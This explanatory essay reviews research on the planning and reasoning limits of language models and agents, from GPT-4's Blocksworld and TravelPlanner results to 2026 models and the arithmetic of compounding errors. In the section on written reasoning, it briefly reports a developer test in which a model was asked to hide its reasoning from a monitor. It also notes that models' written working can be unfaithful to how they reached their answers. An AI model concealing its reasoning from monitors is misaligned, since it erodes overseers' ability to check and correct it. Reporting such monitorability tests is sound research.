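The main evidence on GPT-4 comes from the same research group. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. They made the problems with a generator from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. They also made 200 problems in the Logistics domain, where trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities.

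In the main version of the test, the prompt explained the rules in plain English, gave one solved example and posed a new problem. Other versions left out the example or asked for a chain of thought. GPT-4 had one attempt at each problem. A program translated its answer into the formal language that planning software uses, and VAL, a standard plan checker, tested whether the plan worked.

Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the Blocksworld problems. In a deceptive version, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and a block on the table became a "planet". In a random version, strings of letters and digits replaced the names. The prompt still explained all the rules, and the new names would make no difference to an ordinary planning program.

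The table gives the number of problems GPT-4 solved:

| Test | Problems | One solved example | No example | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 206 (34.3%) | 210 | 214 |
| Logistics | 200 | 28 (14%) | 15 | not tested |
| Blocksworld, deceptive names | 600 | 26 (4.3%) | 1 | 54 |
| Blocksworld, random names | 600 | 12 (2%) | 0 | not tested |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 surprisingly little. The solved example in the prompt gave the state before each action, the reason the action was allowed and the state afterwards, and GPT-4 had to do the same in its answer. Tracking the state this way should reveal when the hand is still holding a yellow block, but GPT-4 solved only eight more problems out of 600. With deceptive names, the prompt doubled its score to just 9%.

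For comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one of the plain Blocksworld problems each. Of these, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of the 39 found a shortest one without being asked to. The sample is small, but the gap between 78% and GPT-4's 34% is large.

They also marked GPT-4's plans more leniently, ignoring all preconditions, so any action could happen at any time, and all delete effects, so no step could undo another. The faulty three-step plan above would pass under these rules. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed because they didn't achieve everything the goal required. Many of its failures were therefore more basic than putting the right steps in the wrong order.

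### Why a wedding plan looks competent

Valmeekam and colleagues divide everyday planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist, what each one requires and what it brings about. The second is choosing among those actions and ordering them so that they achieve every goal without interfering with each other. Language models have an advantage in the first job because their training text describes nearly everything people do. The Blocksworld prompts supplied the knowledge of actions, so they tested only whether GPT-4 could choose and order them.

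In most plans that people request, mistakes in the order of the steps are easy to miss. If a couple asks for a wedding plan, GPT-4 can list necessary steps such as booking a venue, hiring a caterer and photographer, and sending invitations. Suppose the plan sends the invitations in March, books the venue in April, and gives the caterer a final headcount two weeks before guests have to reply. Each step is sensible by itself, and a reader who isn't getting married has no reason to compare the dates. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that people who credit language models with planning are usually either judging the plans very leniently or looking at tasks whose steps hardly interact.

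A user who keeps pointing out flaws until the plan works has done the hard part of the planning, perhaps without realising it. The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. All this may be why the New Atlas reviewer found Auto-GPT's opening plans much more impressive than its execution. A plan can look good on the screen, but an agent has to carry it out without a person filling in the missing steps.

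Travel plans invite the same generosity, so it is useful that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, built a test that checks them. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent looks up flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a fixed database of about four million records, and then writes an itinerary. A script checks the result against two groups of constraints:

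| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Common sense, which the user does not state | everything in the plan exists in the database; nothing essential is missing; each day's activities are in that day's city; the route makes sense; no restaurant or attraction appears twice; the means of transport do not conflict; each stay meets the minimum number of nights |
| The user's demands | budget; room rules, such as whether pets are allowed; room type; cuisine; transport, such as no flights |

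The database also has gaps that the agent has to work around, such as pairs of cities with no flight between them. Graduate students wrote a working plan for each request, taking about 12 minutes on average, so every request has at least one solution.

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 with a longer context window. It produced an itinerary for 93.1% of the 1,000 requests in the main test, but met every constraint for only 0.6%. When the researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt, so that it had nothing to look up, the figure rose to 4.4%. Having to search made its results worse, but it failed on nearly all requests even when it didn't have to.

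The itineraries were better than their 0.6% score suggests. With the information supplied, GPT-4 Turbo passed 80.6% of the individual common-sense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. If the checks were independent and had equal pass rates, about 18% of plans (0.806⁸) would be expected to pass all eight.

These failures fit the distinction between knowing individual actions and combining them into a plan. More than 99% of these plans had a sensible route between cities, but 25% to 37% kept to the budget, depending on the difficulty of the request, and 29% to 37% respected the minimum stays. The total spent depends on every choice in the trip, so a model can't keep to a budget by planning each line separately. A crude program that looked for the cheapest options met all of the user's demands more often than GPT-4 Turbo (31.8% against 23.1%), though none of its itineraries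 also passed the common-sense checks.

### How far the tests apply to agents

There is good evidence that odd vocabulary, such as "feasting" one block from another, affects results by itself, so GPT-4's scores of 4.3% and 2% can't be pure measures of planning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems while leaving the actions and the shortest plans otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every name replaced.

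However, vocabulary doesn't explain the whole drop. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) told GPT-4 what each disguised word meant. A model that could translate the problem and then plan as usual should have scored about 34%, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. The objection also doesn't apply to the 34.3% on plain Blocksworld, which is more relevant to Auto-GPT because its users wrote their goals in ordinary English. The disguised problems are closer to what an agent faces in unfamiliar software, where a command may not do what its name suggests.

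An agent doesn't need a perfect plan in advance if it can correct the plan as it works. Auto-GPT wrote a new plan after every command, so it could in principle fix a bad step once it saw the result. Feedback helped GPT-4 when a plan checker identified exactly which rule it had broken, but a page of search results doesn't provide that information. TravelPlanner's agents could see when an action had failed or returned nothing, and they often repeated it anyway. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo kept searching with the wrong dates even though it got no results each time.

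Even a good description of the fault may not be enough, because repairing one part of a plan can break another. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with railway puzzles in *Seeing Is Not Planning*. The model lays all its track before a simulator runs several cars along it at once. If the layout fails, the model sees images of the failure and can submit a new layout. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, removed the fault it had seen in 175 of 417 first revisions, but only 43 of those revisions solved the puzzle. Given the same number of tokens, it did just as well starting again without feedback. Some actions also can't be reversed by any later plan, such as sending a tweet, which was one of Auto-GPT's commands.

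Real tasks rarely call for an optimal solution, but the tests described above didn't require one either. VAL accepted any plan that worked, including the six-step answer with two pointless moves, and TravelPlanner accepted any itinerary that met the constraints.

A better version of the objection is that the steps of everyday tasks seldom interfere with each other, so even a poor planner can manage them, as with the ten museum lookups. But if so, poor planning is also a weak explanation for Auto-GPT's failures on such tasks. The agent that had to collect campfire songs got stuck even though it had almost no preconditions to violate. GPT-4's Blocksworld score suggests that it would fail at tasks with tightly connected steps, but it does little to explain why an agent would get stuck on an easy task.

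### The same tests on later models

Current models no longer share GPT-4's failure on small Blocksworld problems. The change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to reason at length before answering. The model solved 587 of the 600 plain problems, or 97.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues, who had described earlier language models as approximate retrievers of their training data, called o1 an approximate reasoner.

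The model o1-preview solved only 52.8% of the problems with deceptive names and 37.3% of those with random names. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps, its success rate fell to 23.6% even with ordinary names. When the researchers made 100 goals impossible, it recognised this in 27 cases and wrote a full plan in 54. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions), solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The same group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), therefore still recommended having such models propose plans and a separate checker approve them.

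Within about another year, the comparison with classical planners had also changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. They later added language models from 2026. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes.

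| Solver | Solved with plain names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

The table doesn't include the original GPT-4. The closest model listed is GPT-4.1, a successor released in April 2025 that wasn't trained as a reasoning model. It solved 20 of the 360 tasks. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205, which Corrêa and colleagues think is probably due to its training on problems that require reasoning.

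Disguising names no longer makes the best models' performance collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped it there. But on the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven tasks in total. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its solutions, so wording still affects some models.

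Classical planners keep some advantages. They solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Rovers, a domain about coordinating several planetary vehicles, and did better at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They typically take seconds on a single processor core, and they don't output invalid plans, whereas even a language model with a high average score can.

Current models can also sometimes find shortest plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems that required digging target blocks out of many towers and stacking them. Gemini produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, while the classical planners began to have trouble at about 25. However, the planners were limited to 60 seconds, and Gemini failed to solve roughly four problems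 in ten. When each tower held two target blocks instead of one, so that digging out one could affect the other, Gemini solved about as many problems as before, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%.

The 0.6% score on TravelPlanner is also out of date, and better software around the model seems to account for much of the improvement. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a scaffold that retrieves facts, drafts an itinerary and then corrects it in up to eight rounds. With GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4 Turbo, the scaffold met every constraint on 91.1% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, a set on which GPT-4 Turbo had also scored 0.6%. GPT-4o was no better than GPT-4 at Blocksworld, solving 28.3% of the problems when given one example, so a large gain in the model's own planning ability probably doesn't explain the higher score.

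Newer travel tests are harder, and the best model fails them for a different reason. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, gave 15 models 533 solvable requests, and GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of them. It mainly failed to meet needs the traveler had not stated, such as facilities for a disabled traveler or a family with children, and it missed these on 53.7% of the relevant tasks. It passed every other type of check, including the budget, at least 86.7% of the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, found a similar problem in 18 models, which tended to write feasible but exhausting itineraries. The best models have therefore largely overcome GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with budgets, but others have not. The median model in TREK got only 6.6% of the plans fully right.

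GPT-5.6 also handled impossible requests much better than o1-preview. It refused and gave the correct reason in 97.0% of TREK's 267 impossible cases. Many of these were easier to spot than an impossible arrangement of blocks, because the agent could search for a hotel or flight and find that it didn't exist.

Models still have difficulty with unfamiliar rules in 2026. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 test mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Both models completed mazes that took more than 75 actions, and path length explained less than 2% of the variation in their progress. A switch that operates a gate hindered them much more than path length did. Both models treated this unfamiliar object as if it worked in a familiar way, an error similar to GPT-4's with the deceptive names.

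Models also struggle with problems whose parts interact. On the 200 hardest railway puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol did best of nine models, solving 30.5% at the first attempt and 59.5% within five. In 59% of its failed first attempts, the cars collided, arrived in the wrong order or entered the wrong engine. The weaker models often failed to connect a car to its destination. In a separate set of 180 puzzles, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Terra correct railway layouts and asked it to predict the state of the puzzle at four later moments. It got all four right 91.3% of the time, yet only 22.8% of the layouts it designed itself worked at the first attempt. It could usually predict what the pieces would do but often could not combine them into a working layout, as Valmeekam and colleagues had said of language models in 2023. However, these puzzles are much harder than arranging five coloured blocks, and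 on an easier set of 1,000, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90.9% within five attempts.

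## Reasoning within a single subtask

GPT-4 usually succeeded at a short, clearly stated subtask when it did not have to divide the goal or order the steps itself. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it answered about 90% of school mathematics questions correctly, even when the prompt included useless subquestions. Its accuracy fell quickly when a subtask needed a long chain of steps, partly because of how such models produce text.

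### Computation per token

GPT-4 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It has a fixed stack of layers and runs through the whole stack once for each token it writes. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a second component transforms the result. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it outputs a token, regardless of how hard the question is.

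This design suits a task like counting the words in a list that start with "b", because the model can check all the words at once and add up the results. It does not suit following a ball under five cups while someone repeatedly swaps them, because the ball's position after swap 40 depends on its position after swap 39. But if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

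Li, Liu and colleagues made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Without written reasoning, a transformer's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence. With T written steps, that number rises to T. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a series of reorderings, which is the general form of the cups problem. Even fairly shallow models succeeded with a chain of thought, but models without one needed very many layers or failed altogether.

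How much writing is enough? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer that writes t tokens can thus do at least t steps of ordinary computation, and not much more than t² + n².

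| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only a small class of highly parallel problems |
| About log n | Little more; it still cannot tell in general whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Tracking problems like the cups, however many swaps there are |
| A polynomial in n | Every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

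The limits in the first two rows depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, which training may not find. The theorems explain why GPT-4 could not answer some questions immediately, but don't show that it would have answered them correctly if it had written more before answering.

Auto-GPT's reply format put the thoughts and reasoning before the command, so GPT-4 could do some reasoning before it chose a command. But VueGPT wrote only a few short sentences there, which isn't enough to work through a long chain of dependent facts.

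Models in 2026 still depend on written reasoning, although they need less of it for a given problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. When OpenAI asked the model to hide its reasoning from a monitor, it still appeared to struggle on complex tasks, as expected if it needs the written steps to solve them.

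### One multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured how GPT-4's accuracy changed as single problems needed more steps. They drew each problem as a computation graph. Every node is a value that appears while an algorithm runs, and arrows lead to it from the values used to calculate it. For long multiplication, the allowed operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a number, carrying the rest, and joining digits together. One way to draw 7 × 49 is:

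| Layer | Values | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits in the question |
| 1 | 63 and 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6 | the last digit of 63, and the carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | the last digit of 34, and the carry |
| 5 | 343 | 3, 4 and 3 joined together |

The reasoning depth is the number of the last layer, here 5. The average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 11/5 = 2.2, and roughly measures how much the solver has to keep track of at once. Both grow as the numbers being multiplied get longer. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products before any adding starts.

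The graph also shows why answering immediately is hard. The algorithm finds the last digit of the answer first, but a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the first digit before any of the carries, and it can't change that digit later. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites an early study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, among others, as evidence that models that predict one token at a time are ill-suited to planning. A simple remedy for multiplication is to write out the working first, but this is harder to apply when it isn't clear in advance which later part of the answer will constrain the beginning.

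Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two that are next to each other. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, slightly more than the older ChatGPT's 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Showing the models how to write out the steps helped, but this benefit also disappeared as the problems grew.

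### Was GPT-4 matching patterns?

Dziri and colleagues argue that transformers solve such problems by recognising pieces of computation they have seen before, without learning the general method. Part of an answer can sometimes be predicted without doing the whole calculation. For instance, the last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on 7 × 9, and the models learned shortcuts of this kind.

To test the idea further, they needed a model whose training examples they knew, so they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every step. For each value in a test problem, they then checked how often the piece of graph containing that value and everything leading up to it appeared in the training data. These pieces appeared there much more often when GPT-3 got the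 problem right.

This is good evidence about the trained GPT-3, but only indirect evidence about GPT-4, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training data. It is also a correlation, and common pieces may be easier to calculate as well as to remember.

In 82.3% of the held-out four-digit by two-digit multiplications that the model answered correctly, its written working contained at least one mistake. The model can't have got all those answers by following its own working. An agent's "reasoning" field may be similarly unreliable as a record of how it chose its command.

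Dziri and colleagues examined GPT-4's mistakes by including worked examples in the prompt so that it would write out its steps. They distinguished local errors, where the model calculates a value wrongly from correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it calculates correctly from wrong inputs. GPT-4 got nearly all the values right in the early layers of the calculation, but its accuracy fell sharply in later layers, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers concluded that the models could do single steps but could not combine them.

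That conclusion is stronger than the error counts support, because they show that GPT-4 failed to correct its slips but not that it lacked the method. If GPT-4 had written 7 × 9 = 54 in the example above and done everything else correctly, it would have answered 334. By the researchers' definitions, that slip would produce one local error and six propagation errors. Someone who understood the method perfectly but occasionally got a times table wrong would therefore also make mostly propagation errors.

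### Arkoudas's 21 problems

Arkoudas went further and argued that GPT-4 could not reason at all. Besides making his argument about planning, he tested GPT-4 on 21 problems from a wide range of areas, and it solved none of them. He made up most of the problems and disguised the rest so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them. One of the 21 was a version of Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

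In "GPT-4 Can't Reason", Konstantine Arkoudas focused mainly on deduction, where a conclusion follows from premises if it is true whenever they all are. He also examined GPT-4's explanations, since a model can pick the right multiple-choice option for a bad reason. He found the explanations worse than the wrong answers and concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

People make reasoning mistakes too, but Arkoudas argued that a careless or tired person corrects a slip once someone points it out. In his view, someone who kept making GPT-4's mistakes under repeated questioning would lack basic concepts such as logical entailment.

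This is a reasonable distinction, but it is hard to apply to a model that may answer the same prompt differently each time. GPT-4 scored 59% on three-digit multiplication, so ten attempts would typically include about six successes and four failures, and someone could publish either group alone as proof that it can or can't multiply. Arkoudas also chose the problems himself, so GPT-4's score of 0 out of 21 doesn't estimate how often it would fail at the subtasks in an ordinary job. Even if the problems had been a random sample, the score would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

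These objections weaken the claim that GPT-4 can't reason at all, but they do little to show that Auto-GPT is reliable, because an agent working unattended needs to get its subtasks right nearly every time. Arkoudas wrote that he wouldn't trust a person who made such mistakes to write large amounts of code for a business. That was sensible advice about GPT-4, whether or not it could reason in some sense. He limited his verdict to that model. He thought it implausible that a later system would reason as well as a trained engineer, but said that only testing could settle this.

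### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

By 2025, reasoning models had replaced GPT-4 at the frontier, and the argument started again. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, gave such models four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
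| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change sides on a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n talent agents across a river; no actor may be with a rival's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without extended reasoning, such as the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, reasoning helped on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on larger ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt made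 no real difference. The researchers interpreted these results as a sign of fundamental limits.

Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says the model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The first and decisive objection was that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing cases with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. In the revised version of their paper, the researchers dropped these cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed with just three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

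Lawsen's second objection was that models stopped because a full list of moves would be too long. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). Eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a failure there. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that the models were choosing to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early doesn't fit most of the failures either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255.

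Several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. However, he ran only a few trials, and the models had almost certainly seen this standard exercise many times. Shojaee and colleagues replied that writing a program didn't address their question, which was whether a model could carry out the steps itself. They compared their test to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answers.

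Both objections led to experiments. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi in short stages, with each prompt starting from the position the last one had reached. No single reply had to be long, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies rarely broke a rule but moved disks back and forth indefinitely, much as Auto-GPT's users had seen their agents repeat searches. The River Crossing results show that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are very few solutions.

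The best explanation of the Hanoi result so far is an accumulation of small errors. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from the idea that attention is slightly imprecise. When a model has to pick out one digit among hundreds of similar ones, it also takes in a little of the others. The errors build up with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once they cross a threshold. The predicted accuracy a on a task that involves c tokens is

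a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ the ordinary one. Only two numbers depend on the model and the prompt: r, a rate of noise per token, and q, which is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 tokens, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. On a chart, that looks like a collapse, but nothing special happens at any particular length.

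Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a simple rule for every move, so the model didn't have to find one. Accuracy still fell as the task got longer, and it followed the predicted curve. Accuracy also followed the curve on multiplication and on choosing numbers from a list, two of the three tasks that Dziri and colleagues had used. The formula failed completely for one combination of model and task, Gemini 2.5 Pro adding long numbers, but it worked when the prompt made the model use a fixed method. The researchers suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

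Prompting the model to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which label each digit with its place, also reduced the errors. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. Labelling the digits shouldn't have helped so much if these models simply couldn't combine steps, although the polynomials also change the method a little. The curve's fit doesn't prove that attention noise causes the errors, and nobody has run this test on GPT-4. But the result does show that failure on long puzzles is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand them.

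An agent can often avoid such failures by writing a program instead of working through the steps itself. Auto-GPT could write and run Python files, so it could have used one to multiply any two numbers or print the moves for 15 disks. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models failed on deep circuit problems without tools but did much better when they could run code. A system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The agent still has to recognise when a subtask calls for a program, and GPT-4 didn't always do so.

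### Research-level problems in 2026

Current models are far better than GPT-4 at well-posed problems, and better than nearly all people at many of them. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra at the model's launch.

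The last figure comes from a revised test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the group corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but there was no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 55% on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% on those it had.

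These results also bear on whether a model has a fixed ceiling or just a low success rate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark. The share of problems it had solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%, so more runs would not have solved the rest. All the models of the time combined would probably have solved less than 70%. The limit behaved like a ceiling for those models, but better models raised it within about a year.

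Success is much rarer on open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 unsolved conjectures from a well-known collection and gave five AI systems up to $300 per conjecture. The systems had to settle a conjecture and write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%. That score is low only in comparison with 97.6%, since mathematicians had solved neither problem.

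The 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) are probably the closest thing to subtasks in real research. Each would typically take a world expert a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web, it and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a current model whose weights anyone can download, scored 54% with the web and 50% without it.

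Many of these problems contain several steps that the agent has to work out for itself. One is about the patterns that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The agent has to set up a three-dimensional simulation, solve the equations of fluid flow, extract the velocities at a certain height, and calculate the size of the dominant pattern. GPT-4 would have needed someone to divide the problem into these steps, and would then probably have got stuck on one of them.

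Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they extend a known result with known techniques. People had also prepared the problems extensively before an agent saw them. One expert originally asked for the rate at which a hypothetical particle, the axion, turns into light inside a material. The organisers added a formula for the material's properties, values for the other quantities and two possible masses for the axion, so that the answer became a pair of numbers that a program could check. Auto-GPT's users did not prepare their tasks this way. When Piltch asked for a website for a web design firm, the agent had to decide what a good result would look like, and it could not have checked its work against an answer key.

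In physics, too, researchers reach a concrete calculation only after they have constructed a theory, decided what question to answer with it, and turned that question into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues think this helps explain why AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, although they had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

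GPT-6 Astra's other results suggest that unattended work remains harder for it than well-posed problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test on which it spent roughly 40 minutes per task, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of professional tasks. The tests differ in too many ways for the gap in scores to measure any one ability. But the model solved 40 of 41 research-level mathematics problems, so an inability to reason through a single step is unlikely to explain why it failed more than half of the AutomationBench tasks.

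## How errors add up over many steps

An agent has to get many subtasks right in a row, so a model that solves most of them individually can still fail at most jobs. Suppose the agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent of each other, and any single error ruins the job. The probability of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

Setting pⁿ equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent finishes half its jobs:

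n₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Length at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | about 13 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | about 693 steps |

Xiao used 50 steps as a typical length for a small Auto-GPT task. An agent that got 95% of its steps right would finish about one in 13 of these tasks. At his worst-case price of $14.40 per run, each success would cost about $187, compared with about $24 if the agent got 99% of its steps right.

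Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and then catches and fixes 80% of its errors before moving on, only a fifth of the errors remain. The effective rate is

1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.99

so success over 50 steps rises from 7.7% to 60.5% although the model is no better at the steps themselves. This assumes that checking does no harm. If the agent also spoils 1% of its correct steps while looking for mistakes, the effective rate is about 98% and success over 50 steps is only 37%.

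Small improvements in p increase n₅₀ the most when p is already high. For p close to 1, n₅₀ is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles n₅₀. Raising p from 98% to 99% increases n₅₀ from 34 steps to 69, while raising it from 60% to 70% adds less than one step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to argue that tests made of short questions can understate progress. A model that improves from 99.9% to 99.95% per step scores almost the same on such a test but can complete tasks twice as long.

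The success rate pⁿ falls with each added step but never reaches zero, so the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. In practice, the rate soon becomes too low to be useful. With a 95% chance of success at each step, an agent would complete a 200-step job about once in 28,500 attempts.

### LeCun's argument about tokens

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this arithmetic famous in March 2023, when he prepared a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University. Autoregressive models, including GPT-4, generate each token from the ones before it. In a Twitter post, LeCun let e be the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He wrote that training could reduce e but not eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that were not autoregressive.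 PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the claim in September 2025.

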